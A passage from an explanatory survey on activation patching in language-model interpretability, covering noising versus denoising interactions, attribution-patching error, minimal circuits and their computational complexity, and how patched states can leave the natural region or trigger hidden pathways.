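L9H6 ranks as the second most helpful head by denoising but the third most harmful by noising. It contributes less in the clean run because other heads do the same job there, and removing it slightly raises the logit difference. By contrast, L8H6 matters most of all when the rest of the circuit is working, and restoring it alone in the corrupted run does not help.

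The effects behind these averages also varied a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the average effect.

### Trying to get rid of the interaction

By definition, a component's denoising effect contains no interaction term, so denoising alone misses the heads that only work together with others. According to a count based on Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results, the top 26 heads by denoising include 14 of the 26 in the circuit. They leave out L8H6 and all but one of the heads that detect the repeated name. The top 26 by noising include 19, but leave out L9H6 and several backup heads. Together the two lists contain 23 of the 26. The other three have clearly negative effects in both directions, so ranking by size regardless of sign would find them. Patching in both directions recovers more of the circuit than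 either direction alone, although the combined list also contains heads from outside it.

Corrupted prompts that are closer to the original reduce the interaction. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead of introducing new ones, the interaction nearly disappears and the two rankings almost coincide. But both rankings are then less complete, because they leave out the induction heads, including L5H5.

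Another idea is to patch a whole group of components at once, so that its members can't cover for one another. This moves the problem up a level. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising a set of components $C$ is

$$\sum_{M \in C} \text{PIE}(M) + \sum_{M \in C} \text{INT}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \geq 2}} \text{xINT}(T)$$

where xINT is the extra interaction among the members of each subset $T$. For 26 heads, the last sum covers nearly all the subsets that made completeness impossible to check in full. A small case comes from GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit. Removing one early MLP lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and removing another lowers it by 0.517, which makes 0.891 in total. Removing both lowers it by 1.107. The missing 0.216 belongs to neither MLP alone, because each becomes more important once the other is gone.

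Since nobody can test every combination, Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and treating it as a finding. This is practical for single components, because each needs one noising run and one denoising run, and all of them can share the same two unpatched runs. A researcher who has measured the interaction has little need for a distance score as a warning that it might be large.

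We can't tell from the gap what causes it, though. L10H10, one of the backup heads, has an interaction of −0.368, as we would expect if other heads can do the same job. Yet it becomes no more important when the three main copying heads are patched as well (−0.015, indistinguishable from zero). Another backup head, L11H2, has almost no interaction of its own (0.002), but becomes much more important when those heads are patched (0.596).

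### When a gradient replaces the patch

Attribution patching provides a separate reason to prefer short distances. It estimates the effects of patches without running them, by assuming that the output keeps changing at the rate measured at the base activation. This assumption is usually less accurate over longer distances. If $\nabla Y$ is the gradient of the output at the base activation and $\delta$ is the change that the patch would make, the estimated effect is $\nabla Y \cdot \delta$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each component in the network.

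Zhang and Wang write the error of this estimate as

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad |\text{remainder}| \leq \tfrac{1}{6} L_3 \|\delta\|^3$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the patched activation, and $L_3$ limits how fast they change between the original and patched states. If the remainder is small, doubling the distance in the same direction doubles the estimate but quadruples the error.

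The error in attribution patching is separate from the interaction. In the two-part example, the output is linear in $m_1$ when $m_2$ is fixed, so attribution patching is exact at any distance, even at $d = 2$, where noising and denoising differ by 200%. The attribution error depends on how the output curves as the component alone changes, while the interaction depends on how the component's effect changes with its surroundings. Running the real patch removes the attribution error but leaves the interaction unchanged.

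The errors can be large. Zhang and Wang looked at the five heads with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a test on GPT-2.

Whether the errors grow with distance in practice is less certain, since Zhang and Wang don't plot one against the other. Several of their results suggest it:

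- In one run on Pythia-1B, replacing a word at random moved activations unusually far, and the median error was 42.6%. Two other kinds of corruption gave 12.8% and 13.8%. The run had only 320 measurements, and they treat it as an outlier.
- The estimate for head L4H11 in the "John and Mary" circuit was 0.174 when the true effect was 0.765, which dropped the head from 7th place to 27th. They attribute such underestimates to heads with long activation vectors, which a swap of names can move a long way.
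- Adding the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ to the estimate reduced the error on this task in GPT-2 small from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five shorter steps, each with its own correction, reduced it to 3%. In Pythia-410M the single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch reached beyond the range where the approximation holds. Five steps brought it down to 18%.

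The third result is the most convincing, since the patch stays the same and only the step length changes. But on factual questions in Pythia-410M, five steps lowered the error only from 69% to 64%, and another method that follows the path in ten steps did no better. That method should recover the true effect with enough steps, so either the output curves too sharply for ten steps to be enough or the error has some other source.

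In an older experiment, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) moved the activation for one connection gradually towards its corrupted value. The effect levelled off, so the straight-line estimate overshot it by more and more. Across all connections, the estimates were about twice the true effects and explained only 27% of their variation. Attribution patching underestimated L4H11, however, so it can evidently err in either direction.

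Distance is a poor guide to error across models. Gemma's activations moved more than six times as far as GPT-2's, but the median error for its attention heads was 7.4%, compared with 5.1% for GPT-2. Layer normalisation was a plausible cause of the errors because of how it treats vectors of similar length that point in different directions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2, but attribution patching on the residual stream did not become more accurate.

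Zhang and Wang's warning score accounts for curvature as well as distance. It divides the size of the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ by the size of the estimate. L4H11 scored 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. This is good enough for deciding which patches to run in full rather than estimate.

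### What a close source prompt can't show

Closeness cannot be the only criterion for choosing a source prompt. The closest possible source is the base prompt itself, and patching from it would make the interaction and every effect zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual advice that the corrupted prompt should remove the relevant information and otherwise stay as similar as possible to the original. These two requirements can conflict because patching doesn't reveal anything the prompts have in common, however important it is to the task. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a positive patching result identifies activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts.

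This is why patching misses the induction heads when the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so the parts that detect the repetition do much the same thing in both runs. A researcher would see consistent results from noising and denoising, take this as a good sign, and publish a circuit without the heads that start the process. The prompts with three different names reveal those heads because they remove the repetition. Removing it also produces the large interactions.

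Closeness can hide a mechanism even when the prompts differ in the right variable. If both inputs to the AND gate move only from 0 to 0.4, their sum never passes the threshold of 1, so the output is 0 in all four runs. The interaction is zero, as expected when the states are close, but the effect of each part is also zero, so the gate appears to do nothing.

For "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the closest corrupted prompt would have 1974 as the starting year. Only one ending, 74, would become incorrect, because it is no longer later than the start. Researchers normally use 1901 instead, which makes another 72 endings correct, so patching can have a clearer effect on the model's preference for later years.

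The choice of contrast affects what a patching experiment tests, as well as how easy an effect is to see. Mueller and colleagues hold that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent", and partly for that reason their benchmark specifies one for every example. Patching into "The Colosseum is in" from "The Louvre is in" tests something different from patching in from an Italian translation, so having nearer activations is no reason to prefer one to the other.

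Proximity is therefore a reasonable way to choose between source prompts that change the same variable. If two prompts both replace the Colosseum with the Louvre, and one also changes the tense and adds a clause, the other is better because the extra changes can only add to the differences in the rest of the network. The smaller edit still needs to be checked for what it leaves out. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they changed only the second "John".

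## Is the smallest patch that changes the answer the same as the smallest circuit?

For a patch, the natural equivalent of sparsity is the number of components whose activations the researcher replaces. A breaking set is any set of components whose replacement changes the answer, so the sparsest patch replaces the smallest breaking set. Goyal and colleagues looked for a small breaking set when they copied as few cells as possible from the cormorant's grid into the auklet's.

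Circuit researchers also look for a small set of components, but one that preserves the answer. A set is sufficient if the network keeps its original answer when the researcher replaces everything outside the set. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest circuit. The two searches don't always find the same components, so a researcher can't assume that a sparse patch is a circuit.

### A network with three components

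Suppose a network outputs "yes" when component A is active, or when B and C are both active. All three are active on the base prompt and inactive on the source prompt, so patching a component switches it off.

| Replaced | Still active | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, C | yes |
| A | B, C | yes |
| B | A, C | yes |
| C | A, B | yes |
| B, C | A | yes |
| A, B | C | no |
| A, C | B | no |
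| A, B, C | nothing | no |

The smallest breaking sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. The sufficient sets with no unnecessary components are {A} and {B, C}. The smallest patch that changes the answer therefore has two components, while the smallest circuit, {A}, has one. B belongs to one of the smallest breaking sets but not to the smallest circuit. Neither B nor C is sufficient alone, so {B, C} can't be reduced, but it is still larger than the smallest circuit.

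Noising one component at a time would find nothing in this network, and denoising one at a time would find only A. All three components would pass Wang and colleagues' minimality test, because each matters once a suitable one of the others is removed.

### How breaking sets and sufficient sets determine each other

Every sufficient set shares at least one component with every breaking set. Replacing a breaking set changes the answer by definition, but if the two sets shared no components, the replacement would leave the sufficient set untouched and the answer would stay the same.

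A hitting set of a collection is a set that shares a component with every member of the collection. A set is sufficient exactly when it is a hitting set of the breaking sets. If a set hits every breaking set, it must be sufficient, because otherwise everything outside it would form a breaking set that it doesn't hit. In the example, hitting both {A, B} and {A, C} takes either A alone or B and C together, which gives the two irreducible circuits. Hitting both {A} and {B, C} takes A and either B or C, which gives the two smallest breaking sets.

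Formal explainable AI, which looks for explanations with mathematical guarantees, has the same duality for inputs. An abductive explanation is a set of entries on the loan form that guarantees a refusal whatever the other entries are. A contrastive explanation is a set of entries that could be changed to turn the refusal into an approval. It is a counterfactual explanation without the new values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) extend this duality to circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* and call the breaking sets "blocking sets".

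Any component that changes the answer by itself therefore belongs to every circuit. The residual stream at the last position after the last layer is always such a component, so a researcher who looks for the sparsest patch can always find this one, and she learns nothing from it about how the model works. A small patch is informative only if she has excluded the sites where the architecture guarantees the result.

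The duality also assumes monotonicity, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when more of the original components run alongside it. Real networks can violate this assumption. For example, with a tolerance of 0.2 on the logit difference, Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences is faithful, but the set of 26 heads that contains it is not.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

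Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. They take the weakest kind from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, and illustrate all four with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

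The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with $\oplus$. Equal values cancel, so its output is always $x_2$. Removing a component sets it to 0. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | all six components |
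| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network is smaller | $\{v_1\}$ |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because $v_1$ is indispensable but $v_6$ does nothing. The locally minimal circuit looks irreducible if you remove one component at a time, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful. Hadad and colleagues use $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but removing any one of those five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.

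This can only happen because the network isn't monotonic: $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't. The duality fails here for the same reason. Removing $v_1$ breaks the full network, but $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is a faithful circuit that doesn't contain $v_1$. If faithfulness is monotonic, local and subset minimality coincide, but a subset-minimal circuit can still be larger than necessary, as {B, C} is.

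### Searching for the smallest circuit

The kind of minimality a researcher gets depends on the search method. Hadad and colleagues analyse four methods, all of which repeatedly check whether part of the network is faithful.

| Method | Checks for $n$ components | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | $n$ | subset-minimal if faithfulness is monotonic |
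| Repeated greedy passes | up to about $n^2/2$ | locally minimal |
| Breaking-set search | can grow exponentially | a lower bound on circuit size, and eventually the smallest circuit, if faithfulness is monotonic |

Binary search orders the components and removes longer or shorter stretches from the start of the list until it finds a point where one more removal breaks the circuit. A greedy pass tries each component once and removes it if the remaining circuit is still faithful. On the three-component network, the result depends on the order in which the greedy pass tries the components. If it tries A first, it removes A and then has to keep B and C. If it tries B first, it removes B and C and ends with {A}.

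The breaking-set search uses the duality to avoid depending on a lucky order. It replaces each component of the full network on its own, then every pair, then every group of three, and records which replacements break the network. After each round, it computes the smallest set that hits all the breaking sets found so far and checks whether that set is faithful. In the three-component network, the first round finds no breaking sets. The second finds {A, B} and {A, C}, whose smallest hitting set is {A}. Since {A} is faithful, it is the smallest circuit and the search ends.

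Even an unfinished search gives a lower bound on circuit size. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each breaking set found so far, so it can't be smaller than the smallest hitting set for those sets. For example, if the search has found three breaking sets, no two of which share a component, every faithful circuit has at least three components. Circuit researchers rarely have such a bound, so when a greedy method returns 20 components, they usually can't tell how close that is to the minimum.

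### What the searches found

Hadad and colleagues tried these methods on small vision networks using a verifier, a program that computes limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. A verifier can therefore prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's on every image in a small neighbourhood, whereas an ordinary test checks only a few images.

The first experiment used a greedy pass to look for a circuit that worked on three images of one class at a time, with the other components replaced by zeros. One version tested the circuit only on those images, and the other also required proof that it worked on all slightly altered versions of them. The table gives average circuit sizes.

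| Network's task | Components | Size, checked on images only | Share of those circuits that also work nearby | Size, proven | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Small colour photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

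The quick version took less than half a second on average for every network, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the neighbourhood. Adding one to three components on average was enough to fix this. So some components that a search discards as superfluous are superfluous only on the images it checked.

The proven sizes also depend heavily on the tolerance. For the digits, the circuit's logit for the correct class had to stay within 2 of the network's, which gave an average size of 15.8 neurons. A tolerance of 3 reduced the average to 12.3, and a tolerance of 0.5 raised it to 22.0. None of these tolerances corresponds to a change of answer. When the proof was about the gap between the top two classes instead, the average was 12.0.

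The size of the smallest circuit also depends on the replacement values. In another experiment on the digits, the components outside the circuit took activations from slightly altered versions of the same image. The circuit needed 11.3 neurons on average with the smallest alterations and 23.2 with alterations ten times as large. As the replacements approach the original activations, fewer components seem to matter. In one run of a later experiment, the search returned an empty circuit because the output stayed within the tolerance even when every component was replaced. The same problem arises when the source prompt is too close to the base prompt. A circuit may therefore be small because the mechanism is simple or because the replacements hardly disturbed it.

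To test the lower bound, Hadad and colleagues took 50 digit images and searched for breaking sets of up to three neurons. A network with 34 neurons has 6,579 such sets, so each image required thousands of proofs, which they ran 14 at a time with a limit of 30 seconds each. No circuit was smaller than its bound, and some circuits from the greedy pass matched theirs, so they were the smallest possible. Binary search was the fastest method but left larger circuits than the greedy pass, and the breaking-set search was the slowest.

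These bounds require monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove it on the condition that any mixture of activations from different images in the neighbourhood is also a state that a single image in the neighbourhood produces. Real networks will seldom satisfy this exactly, for the same reason that no text produces the patched king and queen state. No circuit fell below its bound, which is reassuring, but the test covered one network with 34 neurons. In GPT-2 small, there are about half a million sets of up to three attention heads to check, and monotonicity is doubtful because two of the heads oppose the right answer.

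### Which searches are intractable

Faster computers alone won't make these searches practical for large networks. Adolfi and colleagues classified the computational complexity of many such searches in multilayer perceptrons, treating single neurons as the components. They considered both circuits that must work on particular known inputs and those that must work on every possible input.

| Search | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
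|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons to patch so that the source's answer appears | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons that hit every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
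| A quasi-minimal circuit of any size | efficient | open |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible input. The third row describes the patching version of a sparse counterfactual, so finding the sparsest patch is intractable in general, as is finding the smallest circuit.

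Finding the smallest circuit is still hard in a shallow network, and so is finding one that is guaranteed to be close to the smallest. But researchers can run the NP-complete searches with existing solvers for logical satisfiability problems, which often work well in practice.

The second and fourth rows again depend on monotonicity. If faithfulness is monotonic, removing a set of neurons changes the answer exactly when that set hits every sufficient circuit, so the two searches are the same. Without monotonicity, a researcher can still check whether removing the set changes the answer on a known input by running the network once, but checking whether the set hits every sufficient circuit would mean considering every circuit that avoids the set. Monotonicity would also settle the open question about subset-minimal circuits on known inputs, since a single greedy pass would find one.

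All these results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the searches easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against this. They argue that the usual automatic methods, which remove one component at a time, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why such methods often return useful circuits that still contain many unnecessary parts.

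### What counts as one change

All the sizes so far depend on what the researcher counts as a component. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that she must choose the smallest units before looking for a circuit, and that circuit discovery also assumes each unit performs exactly one operation. If an attention head does two jobs, patching it counts as one change but affects both jobs.

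The smallest circuit can depend on how size is measured. Suppose A in the three-component network is an attention head that outputs 64 numbers, while B and C are single neurons. {A} is the smallest circuit if size is the number of components, but {B, C} is the smallest if size is the number of output values, since it has 2 and {A} has 64.

The problem is worse for patches along a learned direction, because even the count of changed numbers depends on the basis, which is the set of directions used to describe the activation. Take four neurons and a direction that involves all of them equally:

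$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1)$$

A patch that moves the activation by 2 along $v$ adds 1 to each of the four neurons. It therefore changes four numbers in the neuron basis, but only one in a basis that has $v$ as one of its four perpendicular directions. Conversely, changing a single neuron by 2 changes all four numbers in a basis made up of $v$ and three similar directions with some of the signs flipped.

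Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, build counterfactuals from edits of this kind. They take the vector $z$ that an image model computes for a picture and move it along one direction $v_k$ from a dictionary of learned directions:

$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

A second network then draws the picture that corresponds to $z'$. As they put it, "The dictionary decides what 'one component' means." One of their dictionaries comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions out of thousands. Moving along one of these directions, within the range found in real images, often isn't enough to change a classifier's decision. They therefore also decrease one direction while increasing another, and add the pair to the dictionary as a single direction. The same edit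 counts as two changes in the original dictionary and one in the enlarged dictionary.

In the extreme case, this makes the count meaningless. The difference between a source activation and a base activation is itself a direction, so if the researcher adds it to her dictionary, replacing the whole vector counts as a single change. For the same reason, a successful patch along a single direction learned by DAS is weaker evidence of a simple mechanism than one along a direction from a dictionary fixed in advance. Bender and colleagues avoid this problem because they didn't fit any of their dictionaries to the classifier they were explaining.

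A fixed dictionary doesn't guarantee that each direction means one thing. The directions in a sparse autoencoder aren't perpendicular, so a change along one can also change the projection onto its neighbours. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6 between them, moving by 1 along the first changes the projection onto the second by 0.6. The labels can also be misleading. In a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, Bender and colleagues found that a direction automatically labelled "tracks" could change the decision. The edited pictures showed that it responded to a central view down a receding track rather than to rails in general.

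The Hoyer measure grades sparsity instead of counting changes, so a tiny change weighs less than a large one. For a patch that changes an activation of $n$ numbers by $\delta$, it is

$$H(\delta) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|\delta\|_1 / \|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $\delta$. The Hoyer score is 1 if only one number changes and 0 if all of them change by the same amount. With four neurons, the changes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both have a count of four, but their scores are 0 and about 0.85. This makes the score more useful than a count when a patch swaps whole vectors. It still depends on the basis, since the patch along $v$ scores 0 on the neurons and 1 in a basis that includes $v$. It also stays the same if every change doubles, so it can't replace a measure of distance.

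## Does a patched state have to be one the model could naturally reach?

The plausibility criterion, applied to patches, would exclude internal states unlike any that ordinary inputs produce. Requiring an exact match is too strict, as the king and queen experiment showed, so a patch should be judged by how far the patched state is from natural ones and whether that difference is responsible for the model's answer.

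### Mixing two natural states

Some patches are bound to leave the natural region, as Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the natural states for one answer fill a disc of radius $r$ around the point (0, 0). The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the edge of the disc. A patch that combines the first number of one with the second number of the other produces $(r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

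$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

which is about 41% too far out.

Nearly every other shape has the same problem. Patching single coordinates is certain to stay inside a region only if the region contains every combination of its coordinates' values. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes does. Some patches stay inside other shapes too. For example, mixing two states near the centre of the disc gives another state inside it. But a researcher who tries enough pairs will eventually get a state outside.

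The proof applies to patches that replace part of a vector. A patch that replaces the whole vector can be unnatural only in combination with the activations elsewhere in the network, which a measure of the patched site alone can't detect.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three interventions in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These were DAS, mean-difference patching (which adds the average difference between two groups of states), and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. They compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three interventions, the altered states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They point out that this doesn't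 invalidate the methods, because a network may ignore the difference.

### Harmless divergence and hidden pathways

A network ignores some changes completely. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a vector for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

The null space of $W$ is the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero, so adding one of them to a state doesn't change the layer's output. For example, suppose a layer just adds two numbers. The states (2, 3) and (7, −2) differ by (5, −5), which is in the null space, so both give 5. Replacing the first state with the second therefore doesn't affect the rest of the network, even if no input ever produces the second. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence from natural states harmless.

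But whether it is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. The change from (2, 3) to (7, −2) doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output. It would mislead someone who claims that the second number contributes most of that output, because that number's contribution has fallen from 3 to −2. A researcher may even move a state along the null space on purpose, to test whether the network ignores the change.

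They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the patch. In one of their toy networks, mean-difference patching produces the intended answer only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. A patch can also leave the answer unchanged on the tested prompts but change it on others, so finding no effect on a sample of prompts doesn't prove that the divergence is harmless.

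A hidden pathway may not matter if a researcher claims only that she can control the answer from a certain site. But a patch that depends on a hidden pathway succeeds through the wrong mechanism, so it does not support a claim that the model normally uses the site to produce the answer.

### The dispute over patched directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch along a single direction can activate a hidden pathway. Their smallest example is a network with one input $x$ and three hidden numbers:

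$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \quad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, which reaches it through $h_3$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, so $h_1$ is disconnected. It does depend on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is dormant because it is 0 for every input.

To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher measures how far each activation extends along $v$ and moves the base activation by the difference:

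$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v$$

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, they differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in the source run. Yet $h_3$, the only number that normally carries the input to the output, still has its base value. The patch works because it uses the difference in $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, to change $h_2$, which can affect the output but is 0 for both inputs.

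The table compares this patch with some others. All natural states in this network have the form $(x, 0, x)$, and the last column gives the distance to the nearest one.

| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Output | Distance from natural states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.83 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.83 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.45 |

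Patching $h_3$ uses the network's real mechanism and patching $h_1$ has no effect, but both produce states equally far from the natural ones. The patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism produces a state closer to them than either, so any distance limit that excluded it would also exclude the patch on $h_3$.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small by running DAS on the "John and Mary" task. It appeared to carry the position of a name, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They argue that such directions are probably common in MLP layers between two components that communicate, because an MLP's output matrix has a very large null space. They consider the residual stream less susceptible, and found a direction there that further experiments confirmed. They also connect the problem to fact editing, where a small change to a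 model's weights can work by activating a dormant pathway, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed DAS, object to calling these directions illusions. They regard the directions as real features of the network's geometry. They mainly criticize the test used by Makelov and colleagues, who split a direction into its null-space part and the rest, patch only the rest, and call the direction an illusion if most of the effect disappears.

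Wu and colleagues apply this test to $h_3$ in the example above, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). This direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output because $2 \cdot (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only along the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. The test therefore rejects the direction that everyone agrees is correct. The same calculation for $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives a loss of only 60%, so the correct direction scores worse.

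These losses depend on keeping the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues note. In this network, the rescaled part is the same for both directions, and patching along it gives exactly 5, so both pass the test, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

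There is also a deeper disagreement, because the same network has a second description. Its output equals

$$(h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3 = x - x + x$$

so it could be said to hold three copies of the input, two of which cancel. The disputed patch replaces the first copy and gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description it changes a real variable. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would store copies that cancel. The weights can't settle which description is right. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ could both be 0 for every input without changing the output, which is good evidence against a claim that the network relies on them.

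Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence from GPT-2 small. The directions in its MLP layers produced the predicted answer for at most 4.2% of swaps, while the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had measured the change in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore see the result as a failure to find any structure rather than the misleading success that Makelov and colleagues describe.

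### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows which patches succeed for the right reason, so there is no way to check whether a warning sign works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, preprint, September 2026) solves this problem by adding hidden pathways to trained models. The models are GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the gender task, the models choose between "he" and "she" in the king and queen sentences. In the agreement task, they choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet".

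Each planted unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP at the last position, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly above the highest value that $u \cdot x$ reaches on any of the benchmark's prompts. If the highest value is 2.0 and $b$ is 2.2, the unit's output is 0 on every prompt. A patch that pushes $u \cdot x$ to 2.7 makes the output 0.5, which then influences the answer. Half of the units respond when a patch overshoots along a direction in which natural states vary a lot. The others respond to movement in directions in which natural states hardly vary.

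The pathways come in four kinds:

- Silent: new neurons that are inactive on all the prompts.
- Hijack: extra input to one existing neuron, which takes it outside its usual range.
- Distributed: the same extra input, spread over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: extra input to 128 existing neurons, with each one held within its natural range so that only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, so they know which patches need the pathways to work. Suppose a patch should produce "she" and gives a logit difference of +2. If the difference falls to −1 with the pathways off, the patch is a wrong-mechanism success. If it falls only to +0.5, the pathways supplied most of the margin, but the patch would have worked without them. Liu and Chen call both cases pathway-dominated.

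The benchmark covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions. Many are deliberately extreme, including DAS patches at up to four times their normal size. Researchers can therefore use the benchmark to compare detectors, but the share of patches that use a planted pathway doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary research.

### Distance doesn't identify the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes have warning scores of 2 and 5, and three genuine ones have scores of 1, 3 and 4. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets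 0.5. A detector below 0.5 tends to give genuine successes the higher warning scores.

The simplest plausibility measure is the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one. On the gender task, its AUROC ranged from 0.21 to 0.46 across models and kinds of pathway, which is worse than guessing. Its best result on either task was 0.62. Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states did about as badly. Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in directions where natural states vary little, had AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82.

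Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can flip the model's decision after a small, ordinary-looking change, while genuine successes often require a larger one. The three-number network above shows how this can happen. The result may also partly reflect the benchmark's many enlarged patches, which include genuine successes with large changes.

Distance can help identify strange patches in general, but not decide which successful patches to believe. When Liu and Chen looked for pathway-dominated patches among all patches, including those that failed, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84.

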